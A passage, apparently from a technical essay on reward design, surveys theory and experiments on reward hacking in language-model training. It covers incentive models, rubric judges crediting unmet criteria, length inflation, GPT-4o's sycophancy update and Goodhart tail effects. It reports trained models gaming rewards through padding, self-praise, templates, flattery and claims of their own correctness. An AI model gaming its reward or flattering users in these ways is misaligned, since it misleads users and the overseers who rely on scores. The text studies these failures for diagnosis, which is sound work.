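4. Spend the saving on a feature whose increase strictly raises V. The score is now higher than under the original plan, which was therefore not the best available.

The student who had planned 10 hours of studying can instead spend 4 hours on each kind of cheating. Both marks stay at 20, and the student has 2 hours left to raise them further.

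### When a weighted sum is enough

The converse also holds. If κⱼ is 1, some weighted sum makes it optimal to spend the whole budget on action j.

The proof uses duality, the fact that a linear programme has a partner problem with the same optimal value. Here the partner problem is to choose non-negative weights on the features that make the return to action j as high as possible, provided that no action returns more than 1 per unit of effort. Since the optimal value is κⱼ = 1, there are weights under which action j returns 1 and no other action returns more. In the classroom where cheating adds 3, a weight of 1/4 on each mark achieves this, since studying returns 1 per hour and each kind of cheating returns 0.75.

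Theorem 3 extends the result to plans that combine several actions. For any such plan, these three statements are equivalent:

- Some weighted sum with non-negative weights makes the plan optimal.
- Some monotone rule makes the plan optimal.
- For every plan that uses only actions from this one, some weighted sum makes it optimal.

An efficient algorithm either finds the weights or shows that none exist. A plan can count as "optimal" here even if a worse plan ties with it. At w = 1/3, for example, the student is indifferent between studying and copying homework.

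The size of the budget and the shapes of the functions fᵢ affect which weights work but not whether any exist. Suppose a student spends all 10 hours studying, and further effort would then raise the test mark half as much as the homework mark. The teacher can compensate by doubling the test's weight relative to the homework's.

The theorem means that choosing a more flexible monotone reward function cannot make up for a bad set of features. If no weighted sum of the features induces the wanted behaviour in this model, a monotone neural network with millions of parameters will not either.

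### Good actions that no reward can combine

Two actions can be impossible to reward together even if each is worth rewarding. Kleinberg and Raghavan use this fact in a proof about computational difficulty, and their numbers can be applied to a health assistant. Suppose that checking doses adds 3 to the accuracy score and that rewriting for ordinary readers adds 3 to the clarity score. Pasting in a polished template adds 2 to each score without improving the answer.

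Each good action has a κ of 1 by itself. But half a unit of each adds 1.5 to both scores, and 0.75 units of the template does the same. No monotone reward can therefore get the assistant to do both. (Kleinberg and Raghavan put the template's figure at 2/3, which would add only 1.33 to each score, but the conclusion is unaffected.)

With a weight w on accuracy, checking doses scores 3w, rewriting scores 3(1 − w) and the template always scores 2. The template scores highest when w is between 1/3 and 2/3, the same range in which studying scored highest. Balanced weights favour any action that raises several features at once, which can include an imitation like the template.

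This also makes averaging rewards risky. A reward for accuracy alone induces dose-checking, and a reward for clarity alone induces rewriting, but their average induces the template. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that averaging two good weighted sums can produce a bad one even when all the good ones induce the same set of actions. They also prove that finding the best achievable mix of actions is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method exists, though the problem remains practical to solve when the designer wants only a few actions.

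Another possible solution comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom, who found in their work on job design that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A team could likewise train one model on only the accuracy score to draft answers, and a second on only the clarity score to rewrite them. In the example, both models would then choose the good action. The team would still have to check that the second model did not make the draft less accurate, since its reward would not measure accuracy.

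### Changing the weights or changing the features

The classroom example shows what a designer can gain from each kind of change. The third column gives the largest weight each mark can have before gaming it becomes a better strategy than studying. A weighted sum can keep studying the better strategy only if these limits add up to at least 1.

| Situation | Marks gained per hour of gaming | Largest safe weights | Total | Weights that work |
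|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classroom | 3 and 3 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 | Test between 0.33 and 0.67 |
| Easier cheating | 5 and 5 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.80 | None |
| Easier cheating, but a supervised test | 3 and 5 | 0.67 and 0.40 | 1.07 | Test between 0.60 and 0.67 |
| Easier cheating, with an oral exam added | 5, 5 and 5 | 0.40 each | 1.20 | One third each |

In the original classroom, a teacher who had given the test a weight of 0.8 could solve the problem by lowering that weight. When cheating is easier, changing the weights doesn't help. Supervising the test would help even if homework stayed as easy to copy, though the test would then need most of the weight. Adding an oral exam would also help, even if students could game it as easily as the other marks.

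The oral exam helps because studying raises all three marks, while each form of gaming raises only one. A new feature is most useful if it rises with the same honest work as the old ones but takes a separate trick to fake. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a review site that ranks restaurants by the quality of their reviews and the number of their visitors. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food increases both. A new feature achieves nothing if the existing trick also raises it. If a single trick adds more than 2 to every mark, no number of marks will help.

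*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) summarises the result as requiring some way of improving to be more cost-efficient than every way of gaming. This is right if efficiency is measured on the whole score. Studying is less efficient than gaming at raising either mark alone, so a designer who compared actions one feature at a time would give up on encouraging it too early.

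A team can estimate these rates by extending the 50-word exercise for measuring sensitivity. One group of writers uses the 50 words to improve an answer. Another group uses them to raise a chosen feature as far as possible without improving the answer, and independent readers confirm that the answer is no better. The team records how much each edit changes every feature, including those the writer wasn't trying to change, and enters the results into the linear programme. If κ for the honest edit is below 1, the solution also shows which combination of tricks replaces it, and therefore which measurements to fix first.

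When no better measurement is available, the direct counterpart of Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage is to leave those features out of the reward and use other means to make the behaviour hard to change. A team can also block a trick outright, for example by rejecting any answer that cites a paper unrelated to the question.

### Agents who both game and improve

Kleinberg and Raghavan's agent receives a score and always wants a higher one. But many real decisions are pass or fail, and people start from different positions. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies this case using the example of a bank that wants to approve many good loans and few bad ones.

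Suppose applicants are creditworthy if they score at least 10 without gaming the score, and a loan is worth 1 to them. At a cost of 1, an applicant can gain 2 points by taking a money-management course, which makes them more creditworthy, or 4 points by shuffling spending between credit cards, which does not. If the cutoff is 10, an applicant who starts at 7 will shuffle spending to gain 3 points and get a loan without being creditworthy. The bank can prevent this by raising the cutoff to 14, because only applicants who start with at least 10 can reach it without spending more than the loan is worth to them.

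Every decision is then correct, but someone who starts at 9 has no reason to take the course, even though they could have qualified by taking it. Someone who starts at 11 has to game the system to get a loan they deserve, because the course alone would take them only to 13. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore judge a rule both by its errors and by how many people end up truly qualified and approved. They prove that maximising this number while approving nobody unqualified is NP-hard in their linear model, but easy if the bank chooses from a fixed list of criteria.

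Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, tested classifiers on simulated agents, using three real datasets and one synthetic one. The agents changed their features by following the gradient of the classifier's loss, up to a limit. Only changes to features labelled as improvable counted towards whether an agent had become qualified.

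On the income data, a cautious classifier, trained to treat wrong approvals as much worse than wrong rejections, ended up with about 80 correct approvals for each wrong one, compared with about 2.5 for an ordinary classifier. But too much caution discouraged agents from trying to qualify. On the synthetic data, two classifiers made no errors once agents could move far enough, yet one scored about 90% on a measure that counts correct approvals and the other scored 100%. With the lower-scoring classifier, some agents who could have qualified stayed where they were, and it correctly rejected them.

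Naggita also found that results were better on average when agents could both game and improve than when they could only improve. This is probably because a cautious classifier's bar is above the true standard, so agents who meet that standard still need some gaming to clear the bar. This comparison limited agents' total movement, so gaming one feature left less room for improving another. In a separate experiment on the law-school data, results improved faster when the limit applied to each feature separately.

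Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*. They assume that the relationship between features and true qualification stays the same after people respond to the classifier, so anyone who acquires the features of qualified people becomes as likely to be qualified as they are. If that relationship and the classifier are both monotone, people respond only by raising features, so nobody becomes less qualified. With a single feature, the best cutoff lies between the one that ignores people's responses and the one that treats every response as gaming. The result depends on their assumption, which is plausible for work experience but false for a list of irrelevant citations.

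Repeated scoring can also favour improvement over gaming. In work by Harris and colleagues that Ahmadi and colleagues summarise, improvements carry over to later rounds while gaming has to be repeated each time, so the designer can induce a wider range of good behaviour. But in the simulations of *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), where people move up and down a series of levels, no set of thresholds produced any improvement when gaming took less than 28% as much effort as improving honestly.

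### How a trained policy differs from a student

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats reward design as the problem of writing rules for a single agent. Economists call such rules incentive compatible when honest behaviour is optimal, and the paper's equivalent is a reward that the agent gains nothing by hacking. The parallel is useful, but a policy differs from the student in several ways that change what a designer can conclude.

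A policy has no hours to spend. Answer length limits it, and so does the penalty that trainers often place on KL divergence. This penalty makes an action expensive if the starting policy rarely takes it, however little work it involves. If training maximises V minus λ times the divergence, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(V/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For an honest answer h and a gamed answer g, this gives

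π(h)/π(g) = [π₀(h)/π₀(g)] · exp([V(h) − V(g)]/λ)

Suppose the starting policy pads its citations 100 times as often as it finds good evidence. The honest answer must then score λ ln 100, or about 4.6λ, higher than the padded one just to become as common. The student switches to studying as soon as studying is worth slightly more than cheating, but a policy may still give mostly gamed answers when the weights barely favour honest work.

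The designer also knows every action open to the student, but nobody can list everything a language model might do. Adding an action to the linear programme gives it another possible substitute, so κ can fall but never rise. Discovering more tricks therefore cannot make a reward safe if κ is below 1, but a single trick that nobody thought of can overturn a result of κ = 1. Reinforcement learning is good at finding such tricks, and the ones it finds depend on what the reward model scores highly. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) showed this by training policies against different reward models.

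Like the theorems on omitted attributes, Lemma 6 describes only the end point of optimisation, and training may stop before it gets there. The student knows about cheating from the start, so has no such delay. A κ below 1 therefore means that the reward is unsafe under strong optimisation, but light optimisation may still improve the answers.

The rates can also change during training. The student has to spend time on every act of cheating, but a policy that has learned to pad citations can do it in every answer by adding a few words. Honest skills can become easier too. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls tasks complements when effort on one reduces the effort needed for another. Learning to check doses, for example, might make it easier to explain them. Since either change is possible, a team should repeat the 50-word exercise with answers from the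 trained policy.

Finally, Theorem 3 covers a single agent, but one policy answers many kinds of question, which makes it more like a whole class than a single student. Ahmadi and colleagues report a result by Alon and colleagues that nonlinear rules can do better than linear ones when agents differ in how their effort affects the features.

Suppose that for one student in the classroom example, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark and an hour of copying adds 5 to the homework mark, while for another these numbers are reversed. The first student studies only if the test's weight is between 0.60 and 0.67, and the second only if it is between 0.33 and 0.40, so no single weight gets both to study. A grade equal to the lower of the two marks does, because ten hours of studying gives either student a grade of 20, while ten hours of cheating and copying gives at most 18.75.

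For a reward model, the two students could correspond to questions about drug doses and questions about coping with a diagnosis, if citations are easier to fake in answers to the first and reassurance is easier to fake in answers to the second. The designer can take the lower of the two scores or let the weights depend on the type of question. Neither change helps with a type of question for which κ is below 1.

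## How the failure shows in trained language models

Omitted attributes, features that are easy to fake and badly chosen weights have all made trained language models worse, sometimes in the same run. The documented cases involve three kinds of score: reward models that favour length and style, ratings from users, and rubrics that add points for each criterion an answer meets. The scored features were nearly always signs of quality in ordinary answers. Some runs ended with worse answers than they started with, while others lost only part of an earlier gain.

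### Length and style

Reward models can learn to favour long answers because the people who compare answers may unconsciously associate length with quality, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) notes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) cites papers from 2023 and 2024 that found that improvements in reward during training often come from longer answers.

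Newer tests check for this bias directly. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, then uses a language model to make the incorrect answer longer, turn it into a list or give it a positive tone, without fixing its errors. A reward model passes if it still scores the correct answer higher. The hard subset of RM-Bench is a similar test, and both of Duan and colleagues' reward models did worse than chance on it.

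These tests show which answers a reward model scores highly, but not how training on those scores changes a policy. Most recent training experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates a group of answers to each question, often 8 or 16. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable.

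*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in this way. Its average answer on a set of chat questions grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). Chat quality improved too, but a modified algorithm that discourages needless length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens, so the extra length brought little or no benefit. Length was an imitable feature here, and the harm was mostly wasted reading time.

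Penalising length can cause a different problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters for 600 steps against an open reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. At 4 points, an answer lost 2 points for including a 50-token caveat. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at their starting levels.

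The penalised reward rises with the reward model's score and with brevity, both of which are usually good in an answer. Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to a correlated feature. The theory of omitted attributes suggests a compatible explanation, which they did not test. Expressions of doubt use tokens, so if they add little to the reward model's score, removing them would raise the penalised reward, even though the answer would lose too much caution for the brevity it gained.

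Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases of this kind. None reported enough evidence to show that the method had removed the bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

### Approval: the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

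OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update that made its model more sycophantic combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which "had looked beneficial individually". One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are sensible to score because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

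Suppose flattering a user loses 1 point on the primary reward, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points for flattery. Flattery still loses 0.6 points with any one change and 0.2 with any two, but with all three it gains 0.2, so the policy learns to flatter. A team that tested the changes singly or in pairs would find nothing wrong. This could happen even if every component were monotone in the feature it measures.

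OpenAI's explanation amounts to saying that approval counted for too much relative to everything else. But an answer can also earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with the user instead of helping. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), suggests this problem too. In it, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

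OpenAI also had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. Its other offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The case is strong evidence that a model can behave worse while winning approval and doing well on tests. The cause is less certain, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the weights, the amount of training or the rise in sycophancy.

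### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for answering a particular question, with a number of points for each. A language model, called the judge, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard formula. When no criterion has negative points, it is

V = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_k g_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

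where wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and gᵢ is 1 if the judge accepts that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for listing three warning signs and 2 for advising the reader to see a doctor. An answer with the dose and the advice scores 0.7 out of 1, and adding the warning signs raises this to 1. Meeting another criterion can never lower the score, so the reward is monotone by construction. But the score also stays the same if the answer adds a false claim about a different drug or four paragraphs of padding.

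Some rubrics also give negative points for faults. The full formula then adds the points for every fault the answer avoids and divides by the sum of all the points, ignoring their signs. No criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data had negative points.

A policy can exploit this reward by getting the judge to credit it with a criterion it hasn't met, which makes the criterion an imitable feature. It can also meet every criterion but do badly on something the rubric leaves out. *CARE* (2026) draws much the same distinction, between a criterion with a loophole and a set of criteria with gaps, and notes that a loophole calls for rewriting the criterion and a gap for adding one.

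### Judges that give credit too easily

To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions for five passes through the data. Their weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, had agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had agreed on 92% in both subjects. Every 25 steps, they calculated the point-weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

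| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weaker judge's medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things the panel unanimously agreed the answers did not do. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the policy's small size did not cause it.

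The policy trained with the weaker judge still ended above its starting score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain (19% by the paper's scores, though Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter). The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of its gain.

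Mahmoud and colleagues also classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In another 35%, it credited the answer with something it had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in almost the same proportions.

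Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a steeper decline. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score its answers to new questions. On difficult medical questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

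Yang and colleagues blame generic criteria such as "well-organized", which appear in many rubrics. A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy list can satisfy such a criterion on every question, whatever the list contains. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which supports their explanation, though they ran each condition only once.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of a criterion that an answer only appears to meet. A patient with a stent asks how often to see a doctor afterwards, and whether that depends on where they live. The criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, but the judge still awards the points.

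To measure how often judges give credit for generic statements alone, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that met it, leaving only the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the points in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When the generic statements were deleted instead, GPT-4o-mini kept 93.1% of the awards and GPT-5.4-mini kept 95.0%. Both judges withheld credit more often when the qualifying content was missing, but they still gave it in most cases where they should not have.

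One such error can reverse what the policy learns from an answer. Suppose four answers score 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and the top score includes 0.2 points for something the answer did not do. The average is 0.6, so GRPO makes the top answer more probable. Without the error, that answer would score 0.5 against an average of 0.55, and GRPO would make it less probable.

When Fan and Yoon trained models with each of these two judges, the reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell. The answers also met fewer of the rubric's requirements overall than before training.

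### Rubrics that leave things out

A better judge cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained by the stronger judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but when it judged again without them, it preferred the original's on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

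| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because 90.2% of the points in these rubrics reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depend on avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

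The rubrics mostly omitted conciseness. They included correctness but gave it few points, so its decline looks more like a trade-off in which points gained elsewhere outweighed those lost on correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they trained only one policy per configuration.

The comparison without rubrics may also exaggerate the harm. Its judges had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. An answer that makes three times as many claims will usually contain more false ones, even if the share that is false stays the same. As answers met more of the criteria for including something, the number of false claims tended to rise, but their share did not. The lower rating may still be reasonable, since readers of medical advice may well prefer fewer false claims, but it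 doesn't show that the policy became more careless about each fact.

The decline was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Length is a more likely reason than HealthBench's rubrics, since answers to these questions grew by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 2.8 on the others. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller decline to the rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding faults, but the policy never trained on those rubrics, so they cannot explain the difference.

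HealthBench's own score rose during the same training, so whether the policy improved on those questions depends on whether one trusts the physicians' rubrics or the models' overall judgement. Human comparisons of whole answers would help settle this.

### Adding a known flaw

In most of these experiments, nobody knows exactly which flaws the judge had at the start. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added the flaws themselves. Their reward was

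V = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

where the clean score came from an ordinary rubric judge, and the bonus was 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases that bless the reader, and praise for the answer itself. The reward is monotone in both terms. The bonus is large, since an answer with a clean score above 0.5 counted as successful.

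Qwen3-4B was trained with each bonus on each of two datasets, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table shows how well the resulting policies did on tests of the skill they were trained for.

| Training | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
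| Bonus for format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for blessings | not exploited | 43.2 |

All six policies trained with the bonus did worse than those trained without it, and four did worse than the untrained model. The bonus was the only thing that changed, so it was certainly the cause.

Policies exploited a feature sooner if, early in training, it was more common in successful answers relative to unsuccessful ones. On the instruction-following data, the odds that an answer contained the rewarded words were 1.09 times as high for successful answers as for unsuccessful ones, and the policy began exploiting those words at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and the policy began exploiting it at step 478. Features are usually scored because they are associated with good answers, but here that association helped the policy learn to exploit them.

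Self-praise took longest to appear on that dataset, but it did the most damage on both tests. A team that stopped checking at step 400 would have missed it on the instruction-following data.

### A gain that survived human judging

Training against rubrics can also produce real improvements. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a model to write research plans and asked machine-learning experts to compare them with the original model's plans. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% (±5.3 points) of comparisons, and the average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. They judged that the trained model's plans met 79.8% of the rubric items, up from 73.8%, though they were lenient about imperfectly addressed items.

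This is better evidence than a comparison by language models, because the experts judged whole plans and are less likely to miss the same flaws as the training judge. But it applies to the model when training stopped and doesn't show what further training would do. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite the paper's warning that gains on self-graded rubrics may not carry over to stronger evaluators.

### Signs to watch for

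These cases suggest several warning signs that a team can check during training.

- One feature rises while the others stall. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the share of points earned for safety disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. For criteria that required checking the facts it rose only from 36.2% to 39.1%, and for criteria about things to avoid it fell from 59.4% to 53.0%. The total still rose from 29.2% to 42.7%, so a team needs a separate chart for each type of criterion.

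- The reward rises while independent judges' scores fall. The direction matters more than the gap. As Yang and colleagues point out, a judge that is always too strict by the same amount will give lower scores, but this cannot make its scores fall while the training judge's rise. At least one judge should work without the rubric, because a stronger judge using the same rubric will miss the same omissions.

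- The independent judge likes the same tricks as the policy. After training with a bonus for self-praise on the instruction-following data, the policy in the experiment by Wang and colleagues scored 10.5 on a general chat benchmark, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. Its instruction-following score had fallen by 8 points. A language model scores that benchmark too, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it shared the policy's acquired preferences.

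- Answers address the wording of a criterion without doing what it asks. A reviewer can read the criterion beside the answer and underline the words that meet it. If there is nothing to underline but the judge gave credit, the criterion needs attention. Claims such as "this answer covers every requirement" belong here as well, since *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge can give high scores to answers that merely assert their own correctness.

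- Perfect scores become common. In one of the runs in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of questions after 600 steps. The rubric can't tell such answers apart, so any other term in the reward, however minor, decides which of them the policy learns from.

- Answers grow longer and start to look alike. In the science run by Yang and colleagues, every answer late in training reached the length limit. Reading twenty answers to unrelated questions side by side is a quick way to spot a template.

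- Experienced testers are uneasy although the numbers look good. Before the GPT-4o launch, the testers' vague complaints were the only sign of trouble that OpenAI reports. A complaint like this is a reason to collect examples and turn them into a test before release, because the existing tests may not measure whatever the testers have noticed.

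## Measuring how far the reward can be optimised

When independent scores fall while the reward keeps rising, training has already gone too far. A team would rather know in advance how far it can optimise the reward. That depends mainly on how large the reward's errors can get and whether the worst answers get the largest errors.

### When the errors are normal noise

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy score V is the true value U plus independent noise Z. If U and Z are normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the score is a gain in the true value.

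If the variances differ, we can look for the number c that makes U − cV uncorrelated with V. Their covariance is Var(U) − c[Var(U) + Var(Z)], which is zero when c = Var(U) / [Var(U) + Var(Z)]. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so U − cV averages 0 whatever the score is. Therefore

E[U | V = v] = v · Var(U) / [Var(U) + Var(Z)]

If the noise has three times the variance of the true value, only a quarter of any gain in the score is real. But that fraction is always positive, so a higher score always predicts a better answer. With equal variances of 1, best-of-16 gives an average score V of 2.5 and an average true value U of 1.25, and best-of-1,000 gives 4.6 and 2.3. If all errors were like this, a team could optimise as far as its budget allowed.

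A team that checks correlations may get a false alarm here. With equal variances, the correlation between V and U is 0.71 over all answers but only 0.30 among the top 1%, because those answers have similar scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses the term "benign" for cases like this, in which the correlation goes to zero while the expected true value keeps growing.

### When large errors are more common

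El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that the result of optimising a score depends largely on the tail of the error's distribution. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal one does. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when pushing the score higher becomes useless for the true goal, and strong when it becomes harmful. In the strong form, the score and the true goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring answers.

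Suppose the true value U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we keep only answers that score at least m. An answer with true value u passes if its error is at least m − u. In the first case, the errors are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.1. Once m is above 1, raising it by another 0.1 divides every answer's chance of passing by the same factor, about 2.7. The mix of good and bad answers that pass therefore stays the same, and in this weak form of Goodhart's law their average U remains 0.90 however high m goes.

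Now suppose the errors follow a heavy-tailed power law, in which the chance of an error larger than x is (0.1/x)³ for any x above 0.1. At m = 2, an answer with U = 1 is 8 times as likely to pass as one with U = 0. At m = 10 it is only 1.4 times as likely, because both answers need a very large error and the difference of 1 in U barely changes how large. For m of at least 1.1, the average U of the answers that pass is m/(2m − 1).

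| Minimum score m | Share of answers that pass | Average U |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 5% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

Selecting the top 5% nearly doubles the true value, and more selection then throws the gain away.

If the true value also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the true value has the heavier tail, a very high score nearly always comes from an excellent answer, and the correlation among top answers approaches 1. When the error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative, but this can happen only under very strong selection. In one example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, harm appears only when about 1 in 4 million answers is selected. A test with a few thousand samples per question would have shown steady improvement.

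They also give a rule of thumb that keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between V and U. This threshold is 14% for a correlation of 0.99, and it falls to 1% only when the correlation reaches 0.99995. The rule fits their examples with a bounded true value, but it can be far too cautious elsewhere, as in the 1-in-4-million example. I would not use it to set a limit, but it is a good reason to distrust a high correlation measured on ordinary answers.

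Their simulation of a recommender shows the same thing. It compared 100,000 algorithms using an evaluation that underestimated how far users' tastes would drift towards whatever they had been shown. The correlation between the evaluation and the true value was 0.8, but the algorithm with the best evaluation had a true value of only 986, when the highest true value among the algorithms was 56,539.

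### Falling below the starting point

In the power-law table, U drifts back towards 0.50 but never goes below it. If the error is independent of U, the answers that pass cannot be worse on average than the answers as a whole, because a better answer needs a smaller error to reach a given score and so is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. The same argument applies to best-of-n and any other method that only moves probability towards higher-scoring answers to the same question.

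So if best-of-n produces answers that are worse on average than the starting policy's, the reward model's errors must depend on answer quality. This happens whenever the tricks that inflate the score also make the answer worse, as padding with irrelevant citations does. Reinforcement learning is harder to interpret, because changing a network's weights can also damage answers in ways unrelated to the score.

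El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that such errors can be arbitrarily harmful. They construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the true value U, but has a heavier tail when U is lower. As selection gets stronger, the expected value of U goes to minus infinity. Checking the reward model's bias and spread separately for good and bad answers would not reveal the problem.

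A small KL divergence from the starting model does not prevent gaming when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that with such errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even under a KL penalty. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's answers has a score inflated to 10,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises the average score by about 100 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. The other 99% of its answers are as good as before.

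Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, which is reassuring about this failure. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications.

### An experiment with a gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI ran the founding experiment on this question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracing the whole curve with human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward in place of human raters. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter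 policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold reward.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in average gold score. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. In the first formula, α is the initial rate of gain and β determines how quickly that rate falls. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training.

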